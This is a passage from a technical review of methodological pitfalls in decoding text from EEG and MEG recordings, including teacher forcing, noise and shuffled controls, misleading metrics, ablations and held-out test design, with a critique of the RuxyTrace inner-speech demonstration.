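Testing on a separate session also guards against this, but only if the classes come in a different order. Ahmed and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one unfiltered block recording and tested it on another from the same participant. It scored 27.7% when the class order was the same and about 3% when it was different. Drift apparently takes a similar course in each recording, so the time since the start partly predicts the class if the order is repeated. A score at chance on a new session is harder to interpret, as in Porbadnigk's experiment.

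A decoder's errors on an existing block dataset can suggest whether it relied on recording order. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that mainly confused letters next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not just letters with similar shapes. If the participants wrote the letters in alphabetical order, this is the same pattern Porbadnigk found.

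Other audits from 2026 found related faults in speech datasets. Adeika and Osuagwu examined "Thinking out loud", a public EEG dataset in which ten people pronounced, imagined or visualized four Spanish words. Which task they did depends entirely on the time within the session, so a classifier could tell imagined from spoken words by drift alone. The companion paper, *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), looked at KaraOne, a dataset in which a rest period always comes before the prompt and the imagined speech. A classifier told rest from imagined speech in new participants with 65% accuracy (chance is 50%). Accuracy was 58% in the strictest check for drift, which trained on the first half of each session and tested on the second.

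*CoupleFlow* (2026) compares this kind of leak with repeated content. The task is to tell from EEG which of two speakers a person is listening to, and the answer stays the same throughout a trial. Training the classifier on other parts of the test trials raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points, because it could recognize the trial. Training it on different trials with the same stories added at most 2.0 points, since hearing a story again doesn't reveal which speaker the person is listening to. Repeated text was the main problem for the text decoders that Yin and colleagues tested, where the text itself was the answer.

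## Text supplied by the language model or the scoring method

A decoder that writes with a pretrained language model can get words right without memorizing any sentences or using the timing of the recording. The language model has learned which words tend to follow others from a huge amount of other text, so some of its output will match the correct sentence by chance. If the test also supplies the correct preceding words, many more will match. Keeping the test sentences out of training prevents output retrieval, but it doesn't prevent these matches, because a language model can predict the next word of a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

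### Teacher forcing on one sentence

A text generator writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. During training, developers usually give it the correct previous words, so that one early mistake doesn't make the rest of the sentence useless as an example. If $x$ is the recording and $w^*_1, w^*_2, \dots$ are the correct words, the model chooses word $t$ by

$$\hat{w}_t = \arg\max_w \; p(w \mid x, w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

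In real use nobody knows the correct words, so the model has to continue from its own:

$$\hat{w}_t = \arg\max_w \; p(w \mid x, \hat{w}_1, \dots, \hat{w}_{t-1})$$

A test with teacher forcing scores the first calculation, although a patient's device could only do the second.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, give an example from a decoder tested with teacher forcing. The participant read "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." Lining up the decoder's output with this sentence shows what happened at each step:

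| Words the model received | Correct next word | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It's | not | a |
| It's not | a | a |
| It's not a | particularly | bad |
| It's not a particularly | good | good |
| ... particularly good | film | movie |
| ... good film, | but | but |
| ... film, but | neither | it |
| ... but neither | is | is |
| ... neither is | it | it |

At the third step, the model predicted "bad". On its own, it would have had to continue from that word, but the test replaced it with "particularly", after which "good" is easy to guess. The model then predicted "movie", and the test replaced that with "film". Each mistake therefore affects only one word.

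The model got five of these nine words right, and a person who had never seen the EEG could have guessed most of those five. A second copy of the decoder, which Jo and colleagues trained and tested on random numbers, produced exactly the same output for this sentence.

Without teacher forcing, mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model picks the right word 40% of the time when all the previous words are correct. The chance that it gets the first four words right is $0.4^4$, or about 3%, so by then it is usually writing a different sentence. For the film review, the copy trained on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

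### The same scores from random numbers

Jo and colleagues tested a 2022 decoder that many later systems had built on. It uses ZuCo, the dataset described earlier, in which people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. For each word a person looked at, the decoder receives 840 numbers giving the strength of the EEG in eight frequency bands at each of 105 electrodes. An encoder turns these into vectors, which the pretrained language model BART turns into text. Jo and colleagues also tried the language models PEGASUS and T5 in place of BART. They put each sentence in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so there was no text leakage.

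They trained every model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested each version on both kinds of input, with and without teacher forcing. The table gives BLEU-1 scores on one of their two selections of reading tasks for models tested on the same kind of input they were trained on.

| Language model | EEG, teacher forcing | Random numbers, teacher forcing | EEG alone | Random numbers alone |
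|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| PEGASUS | 38.2 | 39.2 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Jo and colleagues say teacher forcing increased scores at least threefold, but BLEU-1 rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.6, depending on the model and the tasks selected. The increase was much larger for longer matches. BART's BLEU-4, which also counts four-word sequences, rose from 0.3 to 7.3.

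Replacing the EEG with random numbers made almost no difference. BART trained on EEG scored 39.3 whether it was tested on EEG or random numbers, so it had apparently learned to ignore its input. The one possible exception is T5 without teacher forcing, which did slightly better with EEG in both selections of tasks. But the T5 versions trained on random numbers differed from each other by about 0.4 points, so an advantage of around half a point over the best of them could easily be luck.

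Without teacher forcing, the outputs frequently began with "He was", regardless of what the person had read. Many of the Wikipedia sentences in ZuCo are biographical, so "He was" is a good guess for a model that has learned nothing from the EEG. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models may be memorizing patterns in the training text. None of the test sentences was in that text, so the patterns that helped must have been general ones, such as typical openings and common word sequences, rather than whole sentences.

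The decoder's developers accepted the criticism. On the page for their software, *EEG To Text*, they now attribute the original results to an unintentional bug in the evaluation code and direct readers to the corrected version. In December 2025 Jo's team published a journal study, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis*, which again compares each model's performance on EEG and on noise. Many models did as well or better on noise, and the team calls for stricter benchmarks. The survey *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) recommends three checks: a noise baseline, results with and without teacher forcing, and tests on noise of models trained on EEG.

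These experiments are good evidence that this family of decoders did not use the EEG. They don't rule out that EEG contains information about language, which a better decoder or better data might reveal.

### Newer decoders without the correct words

Other groups have since had the same problem. A project report from HKHLR, a German centre for high-performance computing, says that its researchers could replicate published sentence-decoding results only with teacher forcing, and that the output was effectively meaningless without it.

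In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the 2022 decoder and scored its output with a retrieval test. A program compares each output with the correct sentence and 23 others, and counts it as right if the correct sentence is closest in meaning. With teacher forcing, the decoder passed 68.5% of the time, against a chance level of 4.2%. Without it, the decoder wrote the same sentence for every input and scored exactly at chance.

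Wang and colleagues also tested GLIM, a 2025 decoder designed to work without teacher forcing. Given pure noise, it still wrote fluent sentences that began with "He was". Their own decoder, SEMKEY, first estimates the sentence's topic, sentiment, length and word predictability from the EEG, then gives these estimates to a language model as instructions. SEMKEY produced gibberish when given noise, which the researchers take as proof that it depends on the brain signal. But they had trained it on EEG and used noise only in the test, so, as with NeuSpeech, the result shows only that unfamiliar input disrupts the output.

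SEMKEY picked the right sentence 72.3% of the time from two candidates and 16.2% of the time from 24, both well above chance. Part of that accuracy could come from the topic alone (film reviews or Wikipedia). If the two topics were equally common, a decoder that always identified the topic but had no other information would score 75% with two candidates and about 8% with 24. The encoder also receives a label for the participant and the dataset, and this label sometimes reveals the topic because the newer ZuCo dataset contains only Wikipedia sentences. The topic can't explain all of the 16.2%, so the decoder must also use other information, which could come from the EEG or from the length of the sentence.

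### Reading and recalling the same sentences

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* that the data are part of the problem. EEG changes from day to day even when a person thinks of the same sentence, and nobody in ZuCo reads the same sentence in several sessions. A decoder therefore has little chance to learn which part of the signal stays the same.

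COFETT is a new dataset recorded from two people, chosen from seven volunteers for their scores on an attention test. In each trial, the participant read a Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it at the same pace. The participants went through 1,124 sentences four times over the first four days, then 252 other sentences sixteen times over the next four days.

The researchers first repeated Jo's comparison on ZuCo with eight models and found no significant difference between EEG and noise. For COFETT, they also had the decoder output an embedding instead of text, and scored it by its correlation with the embedding of the correct sentence. Without teacher forcing, their best model reached 17.1%, compared with 7.0% on ZuCo and 6.5% on noise. They conclude that EEG contains linguistic information that a program can decode.

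The generated text did not improve. With repeated sentences, the BART decoder had a BLEU-1 of 14.4 on EEG and 14.2 on noise, and its word error rate was 110%.

Repetition also brings back the risk of memorization. The test recordings came from separate sessions, but the same sentences were in the training data, so every test item was a held-out repeat, and the decoder could have scored above noise just by recognizing some of the 252 sentences. Two of the results fit this explanation:

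- When the researchers replaced the repeats with new sentences, keeping the total recording time the same, the best model's correlation fell from 17.1% to 7.0%. They attribute this to the loss of repeated measurements, which help to average out noise. But without repeats, the text of a test sentence can't be in the training data either.
- Training on more of the 252 sentences raised the score, while adding sentences from the first four days brought no further gain. Zihan Zhang and colleagues explain this by subject matter, since the two sets cover different topics. Memorization predicts the same thing, because only sentences that are in the test are worth memorizing.

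In some runs, the researchers trained the decoder on only part of the 252 sentences and tested it on all of them. A score above noise on the sentences left out of training would show that the decoder had learned something general, but they report only the overall score.

The noise control is also doubtful. All eight models have the same published noise score on COFETT as on ZuCo, to two decimal places, although the datasets contain different sentences in different languages. Separate runs would almost certainly have given different numbers, so the COFETT figures were probably carried over from ZuCo. This matters because a decoder given noise could learn to output the average embedding of the 252 COFETT sentences every time. Since those sentences cover only two topics, the average might correlate with each of them by much more than 6.5%. The decoder could also use the length of the recording.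 The recall phase lasts 0.4 seconds per character plus another 0.4, and the sentences have 6 to 15 characters, so the duration would narrow the choice from 252 sentences to about 25 on average.

The researchers also directly measured how similar the EEG was when a person recalled the same sentence twice. On the same day, the similarity was 21.7% for the same sentence and 21.5% for different ones. On different days, it was 18.3% and 17.7%. Between two people, it was 14.3% for the same sentence and 14.8% for different ones, a gap about as large as the one across days but in the wrong direction. If the recordings do contain information about the sentence, this measure barely detects it.

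### Scores that unrelated text can earn

Even without teacher forcing, some scoring methods, including BLEU, give credit to text unrelated to the recording. Wang and colleagues found that some evaluations compare the output with the correct sentence and several paraphrases of it, which gives a stock phrase more chances to match. When they removed the paraphrases, GLIM's BLEU-1 fell from 26.3 to 7.8. The highest score was then 11.9, from the 2022 decoder that wrote the same sentence every time.

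BLEU also depends on length. If the output has $c$ words and the correct sentence has $r$, the score for a short output is multiplied by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BP} = e^{\,1 - r/c} \quad \text{for } c < r$$

An output half as long as the correct sentence keeps only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its BLEU score. Zhou and Liu (2026) point out in *EEGHyena2* that a test that supplies the correct length can therefore raise BLEU without any EEG, as can one that supplies the first word.

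Metrics based on embeddings are meant to correct a different fault of BLEU, which gives "physician" no credit when the correct word is "doctor". BERTScore, the most common one, uses a language model to compute an embedding of each word in context. It pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the correct sentence, and vice versa, then combines the average similarities into one number. A perfect match scores 1, but even unrelated sentences rarely score near 0, because the embeddings of most English words are similar.

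Xinyu Zhang and colleagues showed how badly BERTScore can mislead by scoring a few fixed phrases against the correct sentences from the English story recordings, without using a decoder. "I don't know" had a BERTScore of 0.80 and a word error rate of 99.7%. "The the" had the highest BERTScore, 0.868, although its word error rate was 95.3%. They compare this with a published MEG decoder, which scored lower, at about 0.84.

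Teacher forcing also inflates scores based on the correlation between whole-sentence embeddings, as used in COFETT. On ZuCo, it raised that correlation from about 6% to about 64%, whether the input was EEG or noise.

One remedy is to report only the gain over a noise control, as Landau and colleagues do. Their decoder's BERTScore is 1.2 points above noise, compared with 3.2 points for d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder. These numbers are much less impressive than 0.84, but more informative. D'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder can use word timing, so its gain is evidence of brain decoding only if the noise had the same timing.

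The audio-matching test of Xinyu Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't use generated text. It is better for finding out whether a recording contains information, but it can't show whether a device writes what its user means. "I am in pain" and "I am not in pain" are close in most embedding spaces, but a patient needs the device to distinguish them.

### When the language model is a fair part of the device

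Someone who builds communication aids could object that a language model belongs in the device. Phone keyboards suggest words, and listeners fill in what they didn't hear. Brain recordings are much noisier than speech, so leaving the model out would make the device worse.

The objection is right, but it doesn't excuse teacher forcing, because a language model in a device has to work from the device's own output. For other uses of a language model, the fair requirement is that the recording and the model together do better than the model alone. If they don't, the device would write equally good sentences with the EEG cap off, and those sentences wouldn't depend on what the user wanted to say.

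*Brain-to-text* (2015) reports such a test for an implanted decoder. The researchers shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place, so the recordings looked normal but no longer matched the words. They then decoded with the same dictionary and language model. *Beyond Parallel Tracking* (2026) describes a decoder that builds a text word by word, scoring each candidate partly by how well it fits the brain recording. The baseline replaces that part of the score with a random number and leaves the rest of the search unchanged.

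Both baselines may be too easy to beat. Random evidence removes the brain's contribution, but it also pulls the search away from sentences that the language model would have produced on its own. A decoder might therefore beat random evidence even if it makes the language model's output worse, as the original word decoder did with the patient requests. Giving every candidate the same brain score avoids this problem because the output then depends only on the language model.

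The language model baseline also needs any extra information the full system receives, such as the number of words or the first word of the sentence. In their survey, Yang and colleagues separate results that used a supplied text prompt from the main comparison. Zhou and Liu compare their EEG decoder with a language model that receives no EEG but writes sentences of the same length.

Reading experiments can give a decoder more information than the length of the text. Zhou and Liu found that readers skipped 46.4% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 13.3% of content words. A skipped word has no EEG in ZuCo, so a decoder that can locate the gaps can infer that the missing words are probably function words. This information comes from the eye tracker, and a baseline matched only for length doesn't have it.

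How much the recording can contribute also depends on when the decoder uses the language model. Zhou and Liu describe an earlier decoder that uses the language model to propose about 300 words for each position and the EEG to select one, so it can never produce a word that the language model left out. Their own decoder uses the EEG to rank the words of a fixed list and estimate each word's grammatical category, and uses the language model only to help choose among the best candidates. The two decoders have almost the same BLEU-1 scores, 21.3 and 21.4.

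A device can meet the fair condition on average and still fail when its user says something unusual. A language model makes "I would like some water" easier to decode and "I would like some wasps" harder. This is usually what the user wants, but it also makes a patient's report of a strange symptom harder to decode. Researchers should therefore test some sentences to which the language model assigns low probability and report the error rate for those sentences separately.

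## Ablation tests and what each one can show

An ablation is an experiment that removes one source of information from a decoder and measures how much the score falls. If $S$ is the score with everything in place and $S_{-a}$ is the score without source $a$, the loss is

$$L(a) = S - S_{-a}$$

The source can be the brain activity, the timing, the language model, or a smaller part of any of these.

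The drop in score from ablating a source measures what that source adds to the others, which may be much less than the information it contains. Replacing MEG with synthetic signals lowered the word decoder's score by only 0.3 points. But MEG without the timing cue was enough to score 9.5%, so the small drop doesn't mean the recordings contained no useful information.

### Six tests and five shortcuts

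Six ablations cover most of what researchers have tried:

- Noise that keeps timing replaces the recordings with artificial signals that have the same word onsets and the same lengths.
- Noise that removes timing consists of separate pieces, all equally long, that share no samples.
- A duration-only test gives the network the length of each word or sentence as a number, with no signal at all.
- A shuffled control uses real recordings but pairs them with the wrong sentences.
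- A language-only test leaves out the brain's part of the score.
- A constant input fills every window with the same values, like the placeholder that Jain used in place of each word's EEG.

In the table, "yes" means that the test exposes the shortcut, because a decoder relying on it would keep most of its score. The first three rows assume that researchers retrain the decoder on the new input.

| Test | Word timing | Sentence length | Language model or supplied text | Recording order | Memorized sentence chosen from brain activity |
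|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that keeps timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Noise that removes timing | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Duration only | Yes | Yes | If the language model stays in | No | No |
| Shuffled recordings | No | Only between equal lengths | Yes | No | No |
| Language only | No | If it receives the length | Yes | No | No |
| Constant input | No | If the length remains | Yes | No | No |

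A high score on noise that keeps timing has three possible causes, so this test works best alongside a second test using noise that removes timing. If the score collapses in the second test, the decoder was using timing or length. If it stays high, the language model or the supplied text must be producing it.

The last two columns contain no "yes". All six tests break the link between slow drift and the labels, so they can't expose a classifier that relies on recording order. That requires false labels assigned by block, or a new recording in random order. A decoder like Makin's also needs the real recordings, so only testing it on sentences that were not in the training data can expose its kind of retrieval.

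### Noise in the test or in training

The simplest noise control feeds noise to a trained decoder. NeuSpeech and SEMKEY passed this test, but that is weak evidence because the noise was unlike their training data. For example, a decoder that relies only on sentence length might measure it by finding where the participant's brain rhythms change at the end of the sentence. Noise has no such change, so this decoder could also pass.

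Retraining the decoder on noise measures how high it can score using the shortcut alone. This takes as much computing time as the original training, which may be why researchers often skip it.

Each version is conclusive in only one direction. If a trained decoder still scores well on unfamiliar noise, it can't have needed the brain activity. If it scores badly, the cause could be either the missing brain activity or the unfamiliar input. When the network is retrained, a low score is good evidence that the shortcut is worth little, because the network had the chance to learn it. This was the result with the synthetic typing signals for Brain2Qwerty. A high score after retraining shows only that the original decoder could have used the shortcut.

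Every ablation at test time has the problem of giving the decoder unfamiliar input, whether or not it involves noise, so Jayalath and Parker Jones also retrained their decoder after removing the overlap between real MEG windows. They could do this because they had rebuilt 96% of the training sentences as well as 91% of the test sentences.

### Building a signal that contains only timing

Retraining on noise can also produce a misleadingly low score if the noise has too little structure. In white noise, every value is independent of the one before. Two overlapping windows of white noise still share the same random numbers, so the sliding comparison described earlier would find the interval between them. But the decoder's convolutional network compresses each window before the transformer compares it with the next. The network detects short patterns and combines them over time, and white noise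 has no patterns that stand out. The average of 150 independent values with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{150} \approx 0.08$, so the compressed windows could all look nearly alike.

Jayalath and Parker Jones therefore built a signal with features that a network can find again after a shift. They did it in four steps:

1. They placed pulses at random moments, about three per second in total, without reference to the words.
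2. They smoothed the pulses into bumps of three widths, with standard deviations of 60, 120 and 240 milliseconds.
3. They gave each bump the same position in all 306 channels but a different random height in each one.
4. They added everything together and scaled the result to a variance of 1.

Apart from the scaling, the signal in channel $c$ at time $t$ is

$$s_c(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \sum_{k} a^{(m)}_{c,k} \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\tau^{(m)}_k)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\right)$$

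where $\tau^{(m)}_k$ is the position of bump $k$ in the set with width $\sigma_m$, and $a^{(m)}_{c,k}$ is its height in that channel.

A three-second window contains about nine bumps on average, and about eight of them reappear in the next window, shifted by the interval between the two words. Each bump's height varies across the 306 channels in its own pattern, so the network can match bumps between windows. The researchers then processed the windows like MEG data, subtracting the average of the first half-second and clipping extreme values.

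The filtered random numbers that Zhang and colleagues used worked too, probably because filtering makes neighbouring values similar, which also creates bumps.

The duration-only test is a useful check on the synthetic-noise test. Jayalath and Parker Jones gave the same transformer only the logarithm of each interval, which a small network first expanded to a vector of the usual size. It scored 22.9%, compared with 22.0% on synthetic signals, so the decoder recovered nearly all the useful timing from the overlap. If the synthetic score had been 8%, the researchers might have concluded from it alone that timing didn't matter, but the duration-only score would have shown that the noise was a bad test.

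### Why noise scores worse than no input

Jayalath and Parker Jones ran a different set of controls for SimpleB2T, the decoder that handles each word separately. They tested it on the 100 short patient requests described earlier, with five MEG responses per word.

| What the sentence search received | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 73.8% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |
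| Shuffled brain data and language model | 88.3% |
| Brain data and language model | 36.6% |

In the language-only run, the search worked as usual but without the brain's part of the score. It still received the number of words, the 92-word vocabulary and a prompt describing a patient who makes a short request to hospital staff. It had no other information, so it produced the same sentence for every request of a given length. These sentences exactly matched two of the 100 requests.

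For the noise run, the researchers calculated the mean and variance of the MEG for each sensor at each time point across 10,000 training windows. They then drew random numbers with the same means and variances and fed them to the trained network. This makes the noise more like the training data, but it still lacks real MEG's correlations across neighbouring sensors and from one moment to the next. The shuffled control avoids that difference because the network processed real recordings, and the researchers then randomly reassigned its output vectors to the wrong words.

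Noise does much worse than no input because the sentence score combines scores from the network and the language model. Without brain data, the score comes only from the language model, so the search picks common phrases, which contain some correct words. With noise, the network still scores every word on the list, and the search uses those scores as evidence.

The settings that Jayalath and Parker Jones chose show how little it takes. They multiplied the similarity between the network's output and a word's embedding by $(1 + 2r)/0.049$, where $r$ measures how well the five responses agree. With $r = 0.5$, the multiplier is about 41. Now suppose the language model considers "water" twenty times as likely as "music" in some position. The language model's weight is 0.5, so this advantage is worth

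$$0.5 \times \ln 20 \approx 1.5$$

A similarity difference of $1.5/41 \approx 0.04$ in favour of "music" cancels it. Noise can easily produce a difference that small, and does so at every position in the sentence.

Jayalath and Parker Jones don't explain why noise also does worse than shuffled brain data, but the agreement term may be the reason. All the noise windows have the same means, so the network may turn them into similar vectors. The five responses would then agree strongly, and the search would put a lot of weight on the same wrong words everywhere. Shuffled vectors mostly come from different words and should agree less, so the output would depend more on the language model.

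This also explains why the language-only figure is the baseline to beat. Jayalath and Parker Jones chose the language model's weight using real recordings, for which 0.5 works well. If they had chosen it again for noise, they would have kept raising it until the noise no longer mattered, and the WER would have returned to about 73.8%. Noise with a weight of 0.5 is a badly adjusted system, and beating it is too easy. The contribution of the brain recordings is the gain over the best system that has none:

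$$73.8 - 36.6 = 37.2 \text{ points}$$

The gain would appear to be 60.5 points if it were measured against noise. The original word decoder's 79.4% is worse than the language model alone, but even that would look useful next to the noise and shuffled figures.

The noise and shuffled runs are still worth doing. They rule out the possibility that any varied input would help the search, and they confirm that the decoder needs the right neural response for each word.

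The baseline has to be measured again for every test set and prompt. On the second, more varied set of 100 sentences, the language model alone had a WER of 91.8%, and adding five brain responses per word lowered it to 44.8%. That is worse than the 36.6% on the first set, but the brain recordings contributed more, lowering WER by 47.0 points. The prompt matters almost as much as the sentences. With a generic prompt instead of the one about the patient, the full system's WER on the first set was 55.2%. Comparing a system that had the better prompt with a language model that had the generic one would credit the recordings with part of the prompt's effect.

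Shuffled controls can mislead even without a language model. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, describe a decoder that outputs the correct sentence five times in a row. If the sentence has three words, the output has twelve extra words and the WER is 400%. If the same output is scored against a different three-word sentence, it also has three wrong words, and the WER rises to 500%. The decoder beats its shuffled control by 100 percentage points, but a decoder that output nothing would do far better, with a WER of 100%. Kunz and colleagues use shuffling to estimate chance in their study, but point out that it tests only whether the output is related to the correct sentence.

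### Removing only a part

An ablation can also remove a few sensors, or one piece of information available to the language model. Jain removed the electrodes at the back and lower sides of the head, nearest the visual areas of the brain. The gain from the current word's EEG fell by about a third, while the decoder tracked the story's context as well as before. Removing any electrodes discards data, which could itself cause a drop, but the unchanged result for context makes it more likely that the lost third came from seeing the word. Some of the remaining two thirds could also be visual, because activity in the visual areas spreads across the scalp to other electrodes.

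Kunz and colleagues simplified a language model for a similar purpose. They asked two participants to count shapes of a certain colour in a grid, to find out whether they silently said the numbers. A normal language model favours "three" after "two" and could turn almost any signal into a rising count, so they used one that handles each number independently of its neighbours. The decoded numbers still rose during the count, by 0.48 and 0.33 per position, where perfect counting would give 1. When they applied the same analysis to ordinary imagined sentences, the numbers didn't rise. This is strong evidence that the count came from the recordings, even though many of the individual numbers must have been wrong.

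Researchers can also do the reverse, supplying a source of information and measuring the gain. In the audio-matching test described earlier, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues found that 95.7% of the program's wrong first choices came from the wrong sentence. When they told the program which sentence the audio came from, accuracy rose from 44% to 88%. Any accidental clue to the sentence could have a similar effect. They also tested their method of combining evidence from windows of the same sentence. Its gain collapsed when they grouped windows at random, as it should if the gain depends on the windows coming from the same sentence.

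### Recordings of inner speech

In December 2026, a team called RuxyTrace announced that it had used a standard language model to decode inner speech, the words a person imagines saying. The recordings came from a study by Kunz and colleagues of four people with paralysis, each of whom had several arrays of 64 microelectrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Two of the four are the participants with ALS from the studies by Willett and Card.

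Kunz and colleagues found that a word produces a similar pattern of activity in this region whether the person tries to say it, imagines saying it, hears it or reads it. The pattern is weaker for inner speech than for attempted speech. They then built a decoder with the same design as Willett's, which worked in real time for three of the participants. They trained it on up to an hour of inner speech per person and earlier recordings of attempted speech. With the 50-word vocabulary of Moses and colleagues, the WERs were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, they ranged from 26% to 54%. When the participants were free to think about a topic, the output was mostly gibberish.

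Several precautions rule out the shortcuts in this report's table for the original study, or at least make them unlikely.

None of the 50 test sentences occurred in the training blocks, so memorizing sentences couldn't help the decoder. For the experiments on single words, Kunz and colleagues chose seven one-syllable words of similar duration with no sounds in common. They also checked whether pairs of words that differed more in duration produced more distinct neural activity, and concluded that duration couldn't explain the results. To compare attempted and inner speech, they mixed the two within the same blocks, because drift between blocks could have been mistaken for a difference between the two.

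These precautions don't automatically carry over to new decoders trained on the recordings, because anyone who trains one has to divide the sentences again. Sentence length may also become a clue. According to the description of the public dataset, also titled *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), a sentence trial lasted until the participant signalled that they had finished. One participant pushed a button, another used an eye tracker, and a third looked at the researcher, who pushed the button for her. Longer sentences therefore tend to have longer recordings.

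### The RuxyTrace demonstration

According to the Russian news report *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* (Antipov, 2026), the system uses a small auxiliary network to convert signals from 128 electrodes into vectors. It inserts these into the eighteenth of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model, which then writes the sentence. RuxyTrace trained only the auxiliary network, not Qwen, using about 1,000 recordings from one person.

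In a test on 100 sentences, the decoder got 21 exactly right and made one word error in another 23. On average, about half the words were correct. The participant was probably the woman whom Kunz and colleagues call T12, who had 128 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the face and mouth. Their decoder had a word error rate of 24% for her, although the test sentences may have been different.

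As a control, RuxyTrace replaced each recording with one from a different sentence, and none of the outputs exactly matched the original sentence. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, if each output depends only on the recording, the swap just compares it with the wrong sentence's text. The 21 outputs that exactly matched their own sentences couldn't also match different ones. Only the other 79 could have produced a match, and they had already failed to match their own sentences.

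The swap makes it unlikely that the test gave Qwen the correct previous words, because Qwen would then probably have still gotten some sentences right after the recordings were swapped. Word accuracy after the swap would be more informative than exact matches, because sentences drawn from a 50-word vocabulary share many words. Antipov reports neither that accuracy nor any language-only baseline.

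The swap also can't show whether a decoder relies on brain activity or on the recording's length. Let $b_i$ be the brain activity in recording $i$, $T_i$ its length and $y_i$ the correct sentence. The original test compares $f(b_i, T_i)$ with $y_i$, and the swapped test compares $f(b_j, T_j)$ with $y_i$, so both inputs change. A decoder that reads words from the brain would lose its exact matches, and so would one that looks up a memorized sentence by the recording's length.

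A swap between recordings of equal length would distinguish them:

1. For each of the 21 sentences that were exactly right, find a recording of a different sentence with the same length.
2. Give the decoder that recording and compare its output with the first sentence.
3. If the output is still the first sentence, the decoder is using length. If the match disappears, it is using something else in the recording.

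There should be enough recordings for this. If the lengths of the 100 test recordings were spread evenly over four seconds, each recording would have a 92% chance of having a partner whose length is within 50 milliseconds of its own, so about 19 of the 21 could be tested. Trimming or padding the partner would make the lengths identical. RuxyTrace could also retrain the auxiliary network on noise with the original lengths, which would take little compute because the network is small. This would measure what length and Qwen can achieve together.

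Length could produce exact matches only if the test sentences also appeared in training, and Antipov doesn't report whether they did. The original test block had 50 sentences, so RuxyTrace's test on 100 sentences must have split the data differently. A session had at most 250 inner-speech sentences in its initial training blocks (five blocks of up to 50), so 1,000 recordings from one person probably include several sessions, attempted speech, or both.

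Attempted speech would make the division especially important. In the sessions with the 50-word vocabulary, the participants went through each block of training sentences twice, once with inner speech and once with attempted speech. Suppose RuxyTrace had 1,100 recordings in such pairs and picked 100 at random for testing. The chance that a test recording's partner was in the training data would be

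$$\frac{1000}{1099} \approx 91\%$$

If RuxyTrace instead kept both recordings of a sentence on the same side of the train/test split, the overlap would be zero. The published results are compatible with either split, so they don't settle whether the decoder recognizes words or chooses from memorized sentences. A list of the training and test sentences would show whether they overlap. The 23 outputs with one wrong word would help too. If most of them are training sentences, the decoder is probably retrieving memorized sentences, and if many are new combinations of words, it must be composing at least part of the time.

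RuxyTrace also tested whether Qwen could pick the right description of a sentence from four options. It was right 62% of the time if it wrote the sentence out first and 25% of the time, exactly chance, if it didn't. The 62% adds little to the transcription result. If Qwen answered correctly whenever its transcript had at most one wrong word and guessed otherwise, it would score

$$44 + 0.25 \times 56 = 58\%$$

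The 25% score is a useful control because it suggests that the options alone didn't reveal the answer. It also means that Qwen couldn't use the inserted vectors to answer questions directly, which isn't surprising if RuxyTrace trained the auxiliary network only to make Qwen write sentences.

The same approach worked with another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, but produced far fewer exact sentences. The brain recordings were presumably the same, so the difference must come from the language model or from how well the auxiliary network fits it. Feeding each system a constant input would show how much its language model can produce without the recordings.

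The last test concerned a privacy lock that opens only when the user imagines saying "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang". Kunz and colleagues' original version worked correctly in 98.75% of trials. RuxyTrace's version blocked all 33 recordings without the password but opened for only 35 of the 47 with it, so it was correct for 68 of 80 recordings, or 85%. The two tests probably used the same recordings, since 98.75% is 79 out of 80. The password came before a sentence, so recordings with it are probably longer than those without. Testing a detector that receives only the length of each recording would show how much of the 85% requires brain activity.

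## Designing a held-out test

None of the six ablations can expose a decoder that uses brain activity to choose from memorized sentences. Exposing one requires a test on something missing from the training data, and what must be missing depends on the claim. Researchers need to test on a new day to show that a device still works the next day, and on sentences whose text isn't in the training data to show that people can say whatever they like with it. Even a large, careful test provides no evidence for the claim if it holds out the wrong thing.

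### What each kind of test supports

Researchers can hold out at least seven different things.

| What the test holds out | What a good score supports | Shortcuts that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | The recordings differ between labels | All of them, including recording order |
| One repeat of every sentence | The decoder picks out a known sentence when the person says it again | Memorized sentences, sentence length |
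| A session | It still does so on another day | The same two, and drift if the order of the sentences is the same |
| A participant | It works for someone new | Memorized sentences, all timing cues |
| A sentence | It works on new text | Word timing, the language model |
| A word | It can produce words it has no recordings of | The language model |
| A combination of words | It identifies each word separately | Word timing |

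The rows aren't ordered by difficulty, because a test can be strict about one thing and lax about another. Testing on a new participant is hard for a decoder because brains differ, but if all participants read the same material, the text of every test sentence is also in the training data, as Yin and colleagues found.

A test sentence can be new and still be very close to a training sentence. Suppose the training data contain "I need my glasses" and the test sentence is "I need my glasses now". A decoder that retrieves the training sentence misses one word in five, for a word error rate (WER) of 20%. Holding out combinations of words addresses this problem. For example, eight subjects and eight verbs make 64 short sentences such as "the nurse waited". Researchers could train on 56 of them and hold out eight, chosen so that each subject and each verb appears in exactly one held-out sentence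 and seven training sentences.

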